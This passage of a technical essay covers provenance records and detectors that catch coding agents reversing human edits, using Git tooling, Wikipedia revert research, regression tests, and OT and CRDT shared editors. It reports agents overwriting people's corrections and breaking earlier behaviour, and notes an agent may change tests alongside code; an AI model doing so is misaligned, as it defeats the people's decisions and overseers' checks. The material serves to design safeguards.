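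Xiao demonstrated Reactant on the paper's own revision history and reports four months of use by three colleagues, who asked questions about the history in conversation and turned frequent requests into reusable commands. That suggests people will put up with writing requests this way, at least if they know the designer. But Reactant records less about a hand edit than about an agent's. The unbound interval preserves the text before and after, so her change from 5 to 1 would be recorded, but without a request or a reason.

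Some decisions span more than one edit. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping a versioned record of a project's decisions, separate from its code. Each entry links a decision to the original request, the code that implements it and the tests or other evidence for it. A decision record also includes who approved the change, under what policy and why. An agent has to state which version of the record its proposal started from, and if the record has changed since then, the system must show the conflict.

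One of their invented scenarios shows why a project should record what it has rejected. A team needs a way for a program to learn that a long job has finished. It rejects having the server call the program back and chooses to have the program check repeatedly. Later, someone asks an agent to "restore callbacks". The current specification doesn't mention callbacks, so the agent can't tell whether the team rejected them or never got round to adding them. An agent faces the same uncertainty when a function has been deleted.

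Ten people tried the system on projects from their everyday work and reported that they understood agents' changes faster and more clearly. Wang and colleagues then compared three ways of presenting a change to the same ten people and collected 60 responses. Decision scores were close to the maximum, which left little room for one presentation to do better than another. The full process is too much work for most edits, so Wang and colleagues reserve it for changes that affect things like shared interfaces, permissions or policy, and leave other local edits to ordinary review. A retry limit could be treated either way, so the project would have to decide in advance whether it counts as policy.

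### Where attribution goes wrong

Git AI's checkpoints attribute any change between an agent's tool calls to a person. But code generators, synchronisation programs and the editor also change files. In the Cursor bug described earlier, the agent's changes vanished when the file was open in two tabs. The next checkpoint would record that a person had removed them. A safeguard using that record could stop the agent from redoing its own work.

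Crediting a person's edit to the agent is worse than the opposite mistake. If the person saves an edit while the agent's command is still running, her change falls between the "before" and "after" checkpoints, and Git AI may credit it to the agent. Her edit would then have no protection, whereas a change wrongly credited to her usually leads to nothing worse than an unnecessary question.

Hooks must also recognise the tool the agent used. Git AI's *Changelog* describes how GitHub's Copilot CLI switched to different tool names, Codex Desktop began adding a prefix to its names, and Cursor introduced a new patching tool. Each change "silently left AI edits untracked" until Git AI was updated. The checkpoint rule would presumably have attributed those edits to the person.

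Shell commands cause the same problem, because an agent can change the limit with `sed`, a command that replaces text in files, without calling an editing tool. Git AI now creates checkpoints around shell commands too, though it may miss files those commands create if the agent isn't working from the project's top folder. For Claude Code, agentdiff lists three editing tools that it captures, but no shell commands. If the agent used `sed` to turn the 1 back into a 5, agentdiff would probably show the 5 as human, and the reversal would then be protected as if it were the person's decision. In Agent Trace, Cursor suggests handling scripts by comparing snapshots taken before and after they run.

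It would be safer to label a change as human only when the editor detected someone typing it, and as unknown when nothing reported it. Git AI's extension for Visual Studio already attributes human edits made in that editor. Agent Trace allows the label "unknown", and Reactant's unbound intervals are similar because they record that something outside the system changed the text, but don't name a person.

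Formatters can change who is credited with a line without changing what the line does. Git AI lists formatters as handled, meaning that an agent's line isn't credited to a human after reformatting. Human edits need the same protection, so that an agent that reformats the whole file isn't credited with the person's retry limit. Agent Blame's matching ignores spaces, but if a formatter splits one long line into two, neither half will match the original hash.

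Lines of mixed authorship are a problem for any system that works line by line. The agent wrote `MAX_RETRIES = 5` and the person changed the 5 to a 1. Agent Blame would find no match and leave the line unmarked, which omits the agent's contribution but does no harm here. Agent Trace's "mixed" label covers both "human-edited AI output" and "AI-edited human code", so the line would get the same label whether the person corrected the agent's 5 or the agent overwrote the person's 1. A record for detecting reversals has to keep the order of the changes and, ideally, the words or characters that each one affected.

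A tool can also lose attribution after recording it correctly. Git AI doesn't carry it over when someone renames a file with `git mv`, and squash merges on GitHub's website lose it unless the project has set up an extra automated step. In repositories with around a thousand commits an hour, some users' attribution notes never reached the shared copy because too many people were updating the notes at once. Git AI now offers a separate store for such projects. An earlier version also dropped the details of human authorship when someone squashed commits during a rebase.

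Rebases can also cause a subtler error when two versions conflict and a person has to choose between them by hand. Version 1.0 of Git AI matched text that had been "tweaked during conflict resolution" back to its original AI author. Its developers have since rewritten that part of the program, but the rule shows how a tool for tracking AI code can treat a deliberate human choice as insignificant. If the person chose a limit of 1 over a limit of 5, the record should show that she made that choice.

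## Compare a proposed edit with the file's history

A provenance record can prevent a reversal only if something checks it before the agent's edit reaches the file. A program that does this, here called a detector, finds the human edits that touched the same place and tests whether the proposed edit undoes any of them. Git already combines two people's changes with a three-way merge, so it makes sense to ask first whether that would be enough to detect reversals.

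### What a three-way merge catches

A three-way merge combines two edited versions of a file by comparing each with their common ancestor. Khanna, Kunal and Pierce (2007) trace the standard method to diff3, a program Randy Smith developed in 1988. *Analyzing and Evaluating the Behavior of Git Diff and Merge* (2025) describes Git's implementation, based on its source code. If a region changed in only one version, Git uses that version's text. If it changed the same way in both, Git applies the change once. If it changed differently in each, Git reports a conflict and leaves the choice to a person.

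In the payments example, Git would combine the file on disk, where the person has set the limit to 1, with the agent's proposal. The result for the retry line depends on which version the agent started from:

| Agent's starting point | Ancestor | File on disk | Agent's proposal | Merged result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Version A, and the agent picks a new value | 5 | 1 | 3 | Conflict |
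| Version B | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

In the top row, the agent worked from a stale copy and never read the person's edit. The 5 in its version matches the ancestor, so Git treats the line as unchanged on the agent's side and keeps her 1. Only the agent's version contains the logging, so Git adds that too.

In the bottom row, the agent started from version B. Nobody else has changed the file since, so Git accepts the agent's 5 without a warning. A merge detects changes that two parties made at the same time, but it can't detect this reversal because the evidence that she rejected the 5 is in version A, which Git doesn't use here.

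Making the agent reread the file doesn't solve this. Once the agent opens version B, the harness records B as the base version, even if the model then writes from the copy of A still in its context window. The merge will then accept the 5.

A Git merge can unexpectedly reverse a human decision, even with no agent involved. Suppose the limit starts at 1, two branches both raise it to 5, and the person on the first branch later changes it back to 1. When Git merges the branches, the limit becomes 5. Git's *Merge Strategies* manual page explains that "only the heads and the merge base are considered", meaning the latest version of each branch and their common ancestor. The first branch ends where it began, so Git treats it as unchanged and takes the other branch's 5.

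### The search, step by step

To find reversals, a detector has to look at versions older than the agent's starting point:

1. Compare the file on disk with the agent's proposal, and list the text that the agent removes and the text that it adds.
2. For the removed text, find human edits that inserted it. For the added text, find human edits that deleted it.
3. Discard edits that the person later withdrew and edits that changed only the layout.
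4. Work out how much of each remaining edit the proposal undoes.
5. Return the closest match, with its author, date and reason.

For version C, the result might be:

```
file:          payments.py, line 12
human edit:    MAX_RETRIES changed from 5 to 1
proposal:      changes it back to 5
author:        the person (typed in the editor)
date:          3 March, 16:05
reason:        a second try can charge the customer twice
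```

If the person hasn't committed her edit, the detector has to get it from a record such as Git AI's checkpoints.

Discarding withdrawn edits matters because reversed decisions stay in the record. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of rules for coding agents, describes an agent that quoted an architectural decision from an old log entry although a newer entry had reversed it. A detector that returned withdrawn edits as matches could mislead an agent in the same way.

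### Match whole files or whole changes

The search that takes the least compute is a hash comparison. Researchers use it on Wikipedia and call a match an identity revert. *WPTokens* (2026), a dataset built from French Wikipedia, counts a revision as a revert if its hash matches that of any of the 15 revisions before it. A detector using this rule would catch a `git restore` that turns version B back into version A. It would miss version C, because the new logging changes the hash.

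*TokTrack* (Flöck, Erdogan and Acosta, 2017) compared two ways of detecting reverts on English Wikipedia, matching hashes and tracking every word. Hashes marked 8.87% of revisions as full reverts, while word tracking found that 14.84% fully undid an earlier revision and 50.65% undid part of one. The hash method may also misidentify which revisions were reverted. Word tracking classed 73.45% of its pairs of reverting and reverted revisions as full reverts and 12.98% as partial ones, and didn't count the rest as reverts.

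Comparing changes instead of files avoids the problem with the logging. The inverse of an edit is the same diff with its removed and added lines swapped, so the inverse of the person's edit changes the 1 back to a 5. If the agent's diff contains that inverse, it undoes her edit, even if it also makes other changes.

Later edits to the file can make the inverse hard to apply. *Decentralized Collaborative Knowledge Management using Git* (2018), which uses Git-style commits for graph data, solves this with a three-way merge. The merge takes the version just after her edit as the ancestor and combines the version just before it with the current file. The retry line is 1 in the ancestor, 5 in the earlier version and 1 in the current file, so the merge produces 5. The result is the current file with only her edit removed, and if the agent's proposal matches it on that line, the agent has undone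 her change. If the merge conflicts, somebody has since changed the same place again, and the detector needs a finer comparison.

`git patch-id` can speed up the matching. It hashes a diff without its line numbers, so a change keeps its ID when it moves up or down the file. It is mainly used to find duplicate commits, but a detector could store the ID of each human edit's inverse and look for it among the agent's changes. The detector would have to split the agent's diff into separate blocks first, because one ID for the whole diff would include the logging. It should also leave out the unchanged lines that a diff normally shows around each change, or an edit to a neighbouring line would alter the ID. This method would only detect exact reversals, since a limit of 3 would produce a different ID.

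Approximate matching tolerates more differences between edits. *Observing Custom Software Modifications* (2016) follows sets of custom patches from one release to the next by scoring the similarity of two diffs, and of their commit messages, from 0 to 1. A proposed edit has no commit message yet, so a detector would have to rely on the diff. It also shouldn't copy the paper's rule that two commits with no file in common can't be similar, because an agent may put a deleted function back in a new file.

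### Search by line

Git's search commands can narrow down which human edits to compare. If the person has committed version B and the agent wants to change line 12, running `git blame` on that line shows her commit.

If a later commit only reformatted the line, `git blame` would show that commit instead of hers, but the `--ignore-rev` option makes it skip a specified commit. *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Change Granularity in Refactoring Detection* (2026) uses the same option to trace code back past a group of commits.

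When the agent only adds text, such as a function that a person deleted, the detector can instead run `git log -S` with a search string from the proposed edit. *PROBE* (2026), which compares the bugs that agents find with those that maintainers fix, has its checker run `git log -S` to prove that a piece of code was there from the start. The search works best with a long, distinctive line. A bare `5` would match many unrelated changes, and a function's first line won't match if the agent has renamed the function.

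Both commands search only the commits that Git still has, so they may miss any that somebody has replaced by amending or rebasing. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (2025) finds rewritten history by comparing successive archived copies of a repository and listing the commits missing from the later copy. A detector should keep its own record of human edits so that it can still check them after the original commits are gone.

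### Follow each token

*WikiWho* (Flöck and Acosta, 2014) introduced an algorithm that follows each token (a word or special character) through every version of a Wikipedia article. The algorithm splits each version into paragraphs and sentences and looks for identical ones in all earlier versions. It runs an ordinary text comparison only where it finds no match. It can therefore recognise restored text, which a comparison with only the previous version would treat as new.

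For TokTrack, Flöck and colleagues extended the algorithm to list every revision that deleted or restored each token. Applied to the retry line, the lists would be:

| Token | First appears in | Deleted in | Restored in |
|---|---|---|---|
| `MAX_RETRIES` | A | | |
| `=` | A | | |
| `5` | A | B | C |
| `1` | B | C | |

Version C deletes the token that the person inserted and restores the one she deleted. In code, the larger units could be lines and blocks instead of sentences and paragraphs. A detector needs them because a `5` on its own could have come from many different edits, while the line `MAX_RETRIES = 5` is recognisable.

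WikiWho attributed 95% of tokens to the right author in its developers' evaluation. *Did I Say Something Wrong?* (2016), which used WikiWho to study Wikipedia's deletion debates, reports that this was 10% above the best earlier method. But the evaluation measured how well WikiWho identified who first wrote each word of an encyclopedia article. Finding reversals in code could be harder because code is more repetitive, and a single file may contain dozens of identical closing brackets.

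### Score how much of the edit is gone

Token histories make it possible to measure how much of a human edit an agent has undone. A simple illustrative score is:

```
          human-inserted tokens the agent deletes
        + human-deleted tokens the agent restores
score = -----------------------------------------
        all tokens the human edit inserted or deleted
```

The person deleted the token 5 and inserted the token 1. Resetting the limit to 5 undoes both changes, so it scores 2/2. Setting it to 3 deletes her 1 but doesn't restore the 5, so it scores 1/2. Flöck and colleagues use the same kind of ratio in their worked example, where a revision that undoes four of the six actions in an earlier revision is a 4/6 partial revert.

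They also found an odd spike in reverts at scores of around 50%. They checked many of these by hand and found that someone had usually replaced a word that had itself replaced an older one, just as the 3 replaces the 1 that replaced the 5. On Wikipedia, most of these edits were probably small improvements. A detector that ignored scores of 50% would raise fewer needless alarms, but it would also miss the change to a limit of 3, which still allows a double charge.

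Similar scores can have quite different meanings:

| The agent's change | Score | Does it reverse her decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Resets the limit to 5 | 2/2 | Yes |
| Sets the limit to 3 | 1/2 | Yes, given her reason |
| Resets refunds but not charges, after she changed both | 2/4 | Partly |
| Moves the limit to a settings file and keeps it at 1 | 1/2 | No |
| Resets the limit but leaves the comment she added with it | 2/11 | Yes |
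| Adds a loop in another file that tries five times | 0/2 | Yes |

The score is 2/11 only if she added the comment `# a second try can charge the customer twice`, which has nine tokens. The comment makes her edit larger, so undoing the retry line counts for less. Scoring each changed line separately would fix this, because the retry line would still get 2/2. No such adjustment helps with the scores of one half, which a reversal, a partial reversal and a harmless move all receive. The score is useful for ranking possible matches, but someone still has to judge them.

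Even a full score doesn't prove that the agent made a mistake. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) studied language models repairing regressions, which are faults that a change introduces into working code. Undoing all or part of the change was sometimes the right repair. In one case, from the Apache Commons IO library, the developers removed only the faulty part of a change and kept the rest. But wrong repairs that passed the tests also often went back to earlier code. The detector should therefore report the match, and whether the tool then warns, asks or refuses is a separate decision.

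### Follow code that moves or changes its name

If the agent renames `MAX_RETRIES` to `CHARGE_ATTEMPTS` and sets it to 5, a line-by-line comparison finds no earlier line with that text. It may therefore treat the 5 as new and give the change only half the score it should get.

A syntax tree represents code by its structure, such as functions, assignments and values, and leaves out the layout. By comparing trees, a detector can match an assignment that has been moved or renamed. *Operation-based Refactoring-aware Merging* (2021) presents RefMerge, a merge tool that detects such changes and undoes them before it compares the branches. If one branch renamed `foo` to `bar`, RefMerge changes the name and every reference to it back to `foo`. Doing the same here would turn the agent's line into `MAX_RETRIES = 5`, which scores 2/2. RefMerge can't undo a rename if a later commit deleted the renamed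 code, so it skips those cases.

Tools that look for renames have to understand the programming language. *CodeMapper* (2025) presents a language-agnostic way to map regions of code from one commit to another, which would suit a project that mixes several languages.

Assuming that every human edit is in the record, the methods would do roughly as follows on four of the reversals above:

| Method | Limit back to 5, with new logging | Limit set to 3 | Deleted function returns under a new name | Loop in another file |
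|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way merge from version B | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Whole-file hash | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Inverse patch or patch ID, block by block | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| `git blame` on removed lines | Found | Found | Missed | Missed |
| `git log -S` on added lines | Found | Missed | Sometimes | Missed |
| Token histories | Found | Half score | Sometimes | Missed |
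| Syntax trees | Found | Half score | Often | Missed |

### Turn the edit into a test

The agent adds a loop to `checkout.py` that calls the payment function up to five times. All of these methods miss the loop because the agent doesn't edit `payments.py`.

A regression test, which checks that existing behaviour still works, can catch this. The test runs a checkout against a simulated card company that always fails, and passes only if the code tries to charge the card exactly once. It has to start from the checkout, because a test that called the payment function directly would miss the new loop. Before relying on the test, the detector should confirm that it fails on version A, which tries five times, and passes on version B. If it then fails on the agent's version, that version has undone the effect of her edit.

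*Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (Da Silva, Borba and colleagues, 2023) uses this rule to check merges. If a test passes on one developer's version but fails on both the ancestor and the merged result, the merge has lost that developer's change. *Automated Regression Unit Test Generation for Program Merges* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2020) calls this "lost behavior" and also requires the same assertion to fail both times.

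Both groups generated their tests automatically, and the tests missed most of the conflicts. SAM, the tool from Da Silva and colleagues, found 9 of 28. TOM, from Ji and colleagues, found 45 of the 389 conflicts they had constructed from real bug fixes. SAM also runs only when both developers have changed the same method, constructor or field, so it would skip the loop in `checkout.py`. TOM follows calls between methods and can find conflicts between files. But it doesn't analyze deleted methods, which is a serious gap because people often correct agents by deleting code.

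In *Detecção de Conflitos Semânticos com Testes Gerados por LLM*, Barbosa, Borba and Da Silva (2025) used the language model Code Llama 70B to write the tests and found one conflict that earlier work had missed. Current models are far better than Code Llama, so all these figures probably understate what generated tests could now achieve. Starting from a known human edit should also make the task easier, because the model has the old value, the new value and perhaps the reason.

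Tests that aren't tied to a particular human edit produce many false alarms. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) used language models to write tests that passed on the existing code and failed on a proposed change. They asked 41 engineers whether the change in behaviour was intended. Eight confirmed a real bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. Engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm, which Becker and colleagues considered negligible.

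False alarms are hard to avoid when a test protects everything the old program did, because most requests are meant to change something. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) uses the term "regression oracle" for the rule that any change should preserve the previous version's behaviour. A test written from a human edit applies this rule only to behaviour that somebody deliberately introduced, so it should raise fewer false alarms.

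Current agents break earlier behaviour when they can't see a test for it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, chains of requests on the same code. In 37–55% of each model's first failures, the agent did what the request asked but broke something else. Of 1,251 places where protected tests broke, 1,111 involved hidden tests for an earlier request in the same chain. The agent had written that behaviour itself, in a conversation it could no longer access. In one case, it concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve" and redesigned code from a previous request. A person's correction is just as vulnerable once it has left the context window, although these failures weren't reversals of human edits.

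The detector should keep its own copy of each test, because an agent that changes the code may also change the tests. When Xu and Wu checked the runs in which Codex CLI had rewritten working code, they first restored the project's original tests. In one project, the agent had replaced a set of named constants with plain text, and the original tests could no longer load the code.

Writing and running a test for every human edit would be slow, and most edits to reports or other prose can't be tested this way. It makes sense to reserve tests for edits whose reversal would cause serious problems, such as the change to the retry limit.

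### How far back to search

Wikipedia's limit of 15 revisions is a practical compromise. Wikimedia's plan for detecting manual reverts explains that the database has no index for looking up hashes, so the software can search only a limited number of revisions. A related Wikimedia design note says that going through all of a page's diffs whenever somebody saves an edit is "probably out of the question".

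If the harness records a version at every tool call, an agent can produce 15 versions in a few minutes, so a detector that checks only the last 15 can miss a person's edit. The detector should instead search a list of human edits, regardless of how many agent edits followed them.

Limiting the search by time isn't much better, because a detector that searched only the past month would miss many of the slower reversals. *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018) examined Linux kernel patches and found that the median delay before a revert was 20 days for one kind of patch and 250 for another. It counted only reverts that named the original commit, because others are hard to detect reliably.

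It would also miss many of the human edits. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that people made 85.7% of the commits that modified code written by Devin, an autonomous coding agent. The agents' share was higher over shorter periods because Devin tends to revise its own code soon after it enters the project. This suggests that people make a larger share of the later edits.

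Searching the full history is probably practical for a single project. Flöck and colleagues set no limit on how far back they looked, and processing 451 million revisions took about 25 days on a 20-core machine, or roughly a tenth of a second of core time per revision. A detector could also update its token histories after each edit and then check a proposal mostly by looking up saved results.

Age can still help rank the matches. To measure conflict on Wikipedia, Flöck and colleagues give each undo a weight of 1/log₃₆₀₀(*t*), where *t* is the number of seconds since the last action on the same token. The weight is 1 after an hour, about 0.72 after a day and about 0.48 after 250 days. If a detector multiplied its score by this weight, an edit from last year would rank below an equally close match from this morning but would still appear in the results.

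## Track edits in documents that people and agents change at once

Several people and an agent can edit a live shared document, such as a Google Doc, at the same time. There may be no saved version between one person's edit and the next.

The simplest way to connect an agent to a shared document, replacing the whole text with the agent's version, erases any changes people make while the agent is writing. Suppose an agent reads a document of payments settings and spends twenty seconds writing a new version. If a person changes the retry limit from 5 to 1 during that time, the agent's version overwrites her change. Database programmers call this a lost update. Sim's developers, whose users edit files together, ran into it with their first attempt at an agent. Each time the agent generated a sentence, their software replaced the whole document with the new text, erasing anything somebody had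 typed a moment earlier. The problem didn't show up when only one person was editing.

Locking text while somebody edits it would prevent this, but it gets in people's way. In *Concurrency Control in Groupware Systems* (1989), Ellis and Gibbs objected that locks slow down every keystroke and that it's unclear how much to lock (a word, a sentence or a paragraph) and when to release it. An agent would make the waiting worse, since it might keep a paragraph locked for minutes.

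### Adjust positions with operational transformation

Ellis and Gibbs proposed an alternative, now called operational transformation (OT), and applied it to GROVE, their outline editor. Each participant has a full copy of the document and edits it without waiting. GROVE sends each change to the other copies as an operation, such as "insert this character at position 0" or "delete the character at position 2". Other edits may have shifted the text by the time an operation arrives, so the receiving copy adjusts the position before applying it.

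Suppose a document contains the word `coast`, a typo for `cost`. Counting from 0, the `a` is at position 2. The agent deletes it while the person inserts a `$` at position 0.

| Step | Person's copy | Agent's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `coast` | `coast` |
| Each makes their own edit | `$coast` | `cost` |
| Each applies the other's edit unadjusted | `$cast` | `$cost` |
| Each applies the other's edit after adjusting it | `$cost` | `$cost` |

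The `$` has moved every letter in the person's copy one place to the right, so "delete position 2" must become "delete position 3" there. Her insertion at position 0 comes before the deleted letter, so it applies to the agent's copy unchanged.

Ellis and Gibbs call a system correct if it has two properties. The precedence property means that if somebody made an edit after receiving another one, every copy applies the received edit first. The convergence property means that all copies are identical once every edit has arrived everywhere. Ordering the edits isn't always enough. If two people delete the same character at once, applying both deletions in either order removes two characters, so the system has to change one deletion into an edit that does nothing.

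*High-Latency, Low-Bandwidth Windowing in the Jupiter Collaboration System* (Nichols, Curtis and colleagues, 1995) simplified the method by adding a central server. Each person's program exchanges operations only with the server, which puts them in a single order and passes them on. The transformation then only has to reconcile two parties at a time. When two deletions cross on the way, the transformation subtracts 1 from the position of the one further along in the text, because the other removes a character before it. If both target the same character, neither has any effect on arrival, because the receiving side has already deleted it.

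### Give every character an identity

A conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT) avoids the adjustment by giving every inserted piece of text a permanent identifier, which later edits refer to instead of a position. The developers of the code editor Zed experimented with OT in 2017 before choosing CRDTs, and they describe the resulting design in Zed (2022).

Each copy of the document has its own ID and numbers its insertions. Suppose the agent types `MAX_RETRIES = 5`, which has 15 characters, so they become `agent.0` to `agent.14`. The person then replaces the 5 with a 1:

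| Character | Identifier | Inserted after | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| `5` | `agent.14` | `agent.13` | Deleted |
| `1` | `person.0` | `agent.13` | Visible |

The identifiers stay the same even if somebody adds a page of text above this line. The deleted 5 remains in the data as a hidden tombstone because another copy of the document may still send an edit that refers to it.

These copies can merge without a central server ordering the edits. If two people insert text at the same point, every copy sorts the insertions by the same rule. Zed sorts them by Lamport timestamp, a counter that goes up with each operation and jumps past any higher number that arrives. An edit therefore always has a higher timestamp than any edit its author's copy had already received.

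Zed also attaches a version vector to each deletion, which lists the latest operation received from every other copy. The deletion removes only text that its author could see at the time, so if the agent deletes a paragraph while the person is adding a sentence to it, her sentence survives.

### What each operation records, and how it gets lost

A CRDT records much of an edit's provenance in order to keep copies of a document in sync. An insertion's identifier shows which copy it came from and where it falls in that copy's sequence of edits. Some designs also record what each edit was based on. *Undo and Redo Support for Replicated Registers* (Stewen and Kleppmann, 2024) describes a design in which every operation on a value, such as a rectangle's colour, lists the operations it overwrote, called its predecessors. If the retry limit were such a value, "set to 1" would link back to "set to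 5".

But the identifier belongs to a copy of the document, not to a person. Yjs, a popular CRDT library, gives each client a random 53-bit number, so the application has to record which number is the agent's. If the agent writes through a person's browser session, its edits will probably carry that person's number. A Lamport timestamp also doesn't record the time of day, and the operations don't include the reason for an edit.

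When someone deletes text, Yjs marks it as deleted but doesn't store who deleted it or when. In the forum thread *How to trace delete modification*, a developer has one client type ten characters and another delete the last seven, and finds that the deleted text still carries the first client's number. This gap matters because people often correct agents by deleting the agents' text. A talk listed in FOSDEM's *BlockNote, Prosemirror and Yjs 14* previewed tracked changes for Yjs 14, along with a history of who wrote what and when.

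Compaction can erase even more. With garbage collection on, Yjs discards deleted text and keeps only its length. After the person deletes the 5, the tombstone shows that one character was there but not which one, so a detector can't tell that a later 5 restores it. According to a reply in the forum thread *Gc、snapshot and doc diff*, comparing versions requires turning garbage collection off, which mainly increases storage use. Electric (2026), which hosts Yjs documents, also deletes old snapshots as it generates new ones. Undo needs the same old data, and the survey *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2018) notes that supporting undo is likely to limit how far a system can compress its records.

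### Undo can reverse somebody else's edit

Undo is a deliberate reversal, so designers of shared editors have had to decide whose edits it may remove. Suppose the retry limit starts at 2, the agent sets it to 5, the person sets it to 1, and the agent then calls an undo tool:

| Type of undo | What it does | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Undoes the latest edit by anyone | 5 |
| Local | Returns to the value before the agent's own latest edit | 2 |
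| Blocked | Refuses, because somebody else has changed the value since | 1 |

Stewen and Kleppmann tested Google Sheets, Google Slides, Excel Online, PowerPoint Online, Figma and Miro. All except Miro use local undo, which lets one user's undo wipe out another user's later change to the same value. Miro blocks such an undo. Stewen and Kleppmann prefer local undo because people know about their own edits but may not have seen anyone else's. That makes sense for a person who can see the result and press redo. An agent may never look at the result, so blocking seems safer for its undo tool.

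Selective undo lets a user remove any chosen edit, however old and whoever made it. The software usually applies the edit's inverse, after adjusting it for later edits that may have moved the text. Prakash and Knister's method, from the early 1990s, moves the old edit forward past each later one, adjusting it as it goes, and reports a conflict if a later edit depends on it. Sun's *Undo any operation at any time in group editors* (2000) aimed to make undo possible in those cases too.

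Stewen and Kleppmann's undo creates a "restore" operation instead of an inverse. This operation points to an earlier edit and returns the value to what it was just before that edit. Redo works the same way, restoring the value from before the undo. Zed counts how many times each operation has been undone or redone, and an odd count means the operation is currently undone. When Zed described this in 2022, users could undo only their own operations.

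Yjs can limit undo to changes from chosen sources. According to its *Y.UndoManager* documentation, a program can label each change with an origin, and the undo manager stores reverse operations only for the origins it tracks. An application could use this for a button that undoes only the agent's changes. By default, the manager merges changes made within 500 milliseconds of each other into one undo step. An agent can make many unrelated edits in that time, so the application would need to set this interval to 0 to keep them separate.

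In *How to use UndoManager in best practice*, a developer complains about how Yjs handles undo when only some changes are tracked. If a tracked change sets a value to 1 and an untracked one then sets it to 2, undo does nothing. If another tracked change then sets it to 3, undo returns it to 2, but the developer wanted 1. Stewen and Kleppmann also found that Yjs can't provide local undo, because an edit from an untracked origin blocks it. But this is the right behaviour if an agent made the tracked changes and a person made the untracked one, since undoing the agent's work leaves the person's value in place.

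### Recognise the inverse of a person's edit

The data that makes undo possible can also help a detector find reversals. The check depends on the type of operation the agent sends:

- **An undo or restore operation** already identifies the edit it targets. The detector looks up who made that edit, and whether the restored state would also remove a later edit by a person.
- **A new value in a setting** has predecessors. If the agent sets the limit to 5, the links lead back to the person's 1 and then to the agent's earlier 5. The new value matches the one she replaced, so the operation is the inverse of hers.
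- **New text** has new identifiers, so the detector has to compare content. The agent deletes `person.0` and inserts a 5 as `agent.15`. The deleted character is one the person inserted, and the new one matches the tombstone she left in the same place.

With OT, the detector can update the inverse of her edit as later edits shift the text, the same way selective undo does. In `MAX_RETRIES = 5`, the 5 is at position 14, so the inverse of her edit is "delete the character at position 14 and insert a 5 there". If somebody then adds 40 characters above the line, the position in the inverse becomes 54. An agent's operation that deletes the character at position 54 and inserts a 5 there matches the updated inverse exactly.

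This is more precise than comparing saved files, because the detector can use a record of which characters each edit changed, even if nobody has committed anything. To find reinserted text, it needs tombstones that still contain the deleted text and a record of who made each deletion. Yjs's standard data doesn't include who made each deletion. Like the text comparisons, the detector would still miss a payment loop added in another file.

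### Copies can agree on the wrong value

OT and CRDTs guarantee that all copies end up the same, but not that a person's decision survives. Nichols and colleagues point out that a transformation that resolved every conflict by deleting everything would also make the copies match, though it "would probably not satisfy many users".

In the payments example, suppose everyone's copy has the limit at 1 when the agent deletes the 1 and types a 5. Every copy then shows 5. There is no conflict to report, because the agent's edit came after the person's.

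Simultaneous edits can produce a value that nobody chose. Suppose the limit is still 5, and the person replaces it with 1 while the agent replaces it with 3. A text CRDT deletes the 5 once and keeps both new characters, so the limit becomes 13 or 31, depending on how it orders them. Storing the limit as a single value avoids this. A Yjs map keeps the last entry and marks the other as deleted, while Stewen and Kleppmann use a multi-valued register, which keeps both 1 and 3 so that the application can ask somebody to choose.

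The record can also make it look as if an agent knew about an edit it had never seen. The agent's copy of the document may receive the person's 1 within milliseconds, while the model is still writing from the older text in its context window. When the agent's 5 arrives, the CRDT treats it as a response to her 1. *CRDTs are not enough when your coworker is an agent* describes this problem, where the merge accepts output based on "a state that no longer exists". The fix it describes is an added layer that checks for other people's activity, locks and approvals before an agent can write. For provenance, the harness should also store the version it last showed the model, because the CRDT records only what the agent's copy had received.

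### Don't turn a whole-file write into new text

Many agents return a complete file. The easiest way to put it into a shared document is to delete all the old characters and insert the new ones, but that breaks the link between the text and its history. Suppose a person set a limit to 1 and the agent's version correctly keeps it. That 1 is now a new character with the agent's identifier, and the person's original 1 is a tombstone. The record now credits the limit to the agent, so a detector that relies on the visible text would let the next agent change it without a warning.

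Replacing text also disrupts anything else attached to the old characters. The forum thread *Avoiding y-prosemirror "undo"* describes a plugin that replaces the whole document in the editor whenever somebody uses undo. Annotations lose their positions, even though almost the same text comes back. If someone is typing during the replacement, their latest words may also end up before or after the new text, because the passage around them is gone.

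A better method is to compare the agent's file with the version the model read and apply only the differences to the current document, as in a three-way merge. If the agent worked from version A, this adds its logging and keeps the person's change from 5 to 1. Comparing the agent's file with the current document instead would make the old 5 look like the agent's change, and applying it would undo her edit. The system therefore must be able to rebuild the version the model read.

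### Put the agent inside the document

Giving the agent small editing operations avoids the conversion. The idea predates language-model agents. xi-editor's *CRDT* design document proposed a CRDT so that plugins could change text in the background while a person typed.

*AI agents as CRDT peers* (Willis, 2026) describes a demonstration editor that Electric built on Yjs. Its agent, Electra, runs on a server with its own copy of the document, and people see its cursor move as it writes. The model edits only through tools. It searches for exact text and gets back a handle tied to the matching characters, then places its cursor there and inserts text. The handle stays valid if somebody types above it. In "rewrite" mode the agent replaces a selected passage, so those characters still lose their identity, but the rest of the document is unaffected.

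Electra can keep working after the person closes her laptop, so she may not be watching when it changes something. The agent can post a summary of its edits in the chat, which is also saved. The label that marks Electra as an agent is less durable, because Willis's code stores it with the data for cursors and online status, which Electric's service deletes when nobody is connected. To know which edits were Electra's, a detector would have to save the link between Electra's name and its client number. In weaver's *AI Agent* design, each agent commits its changes with an origin such as `agent-N`, so the label is part of the edit.

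Zed is building a more complete record for code. Zed's *Software Is Made Between Commits* (2026) announced DeltaDB, a version-control system that records every operation between Git commits and stores it next to the message that led to it. A person or an agent can start from any line and find the conversation that produced it and every later conversation that touched it. In August, *Introducing Delta* (2026) opened a private beta of an application that uses DeltaDB. People and agents share one set of files and one conversation in the application, which also connects to Claude Code.

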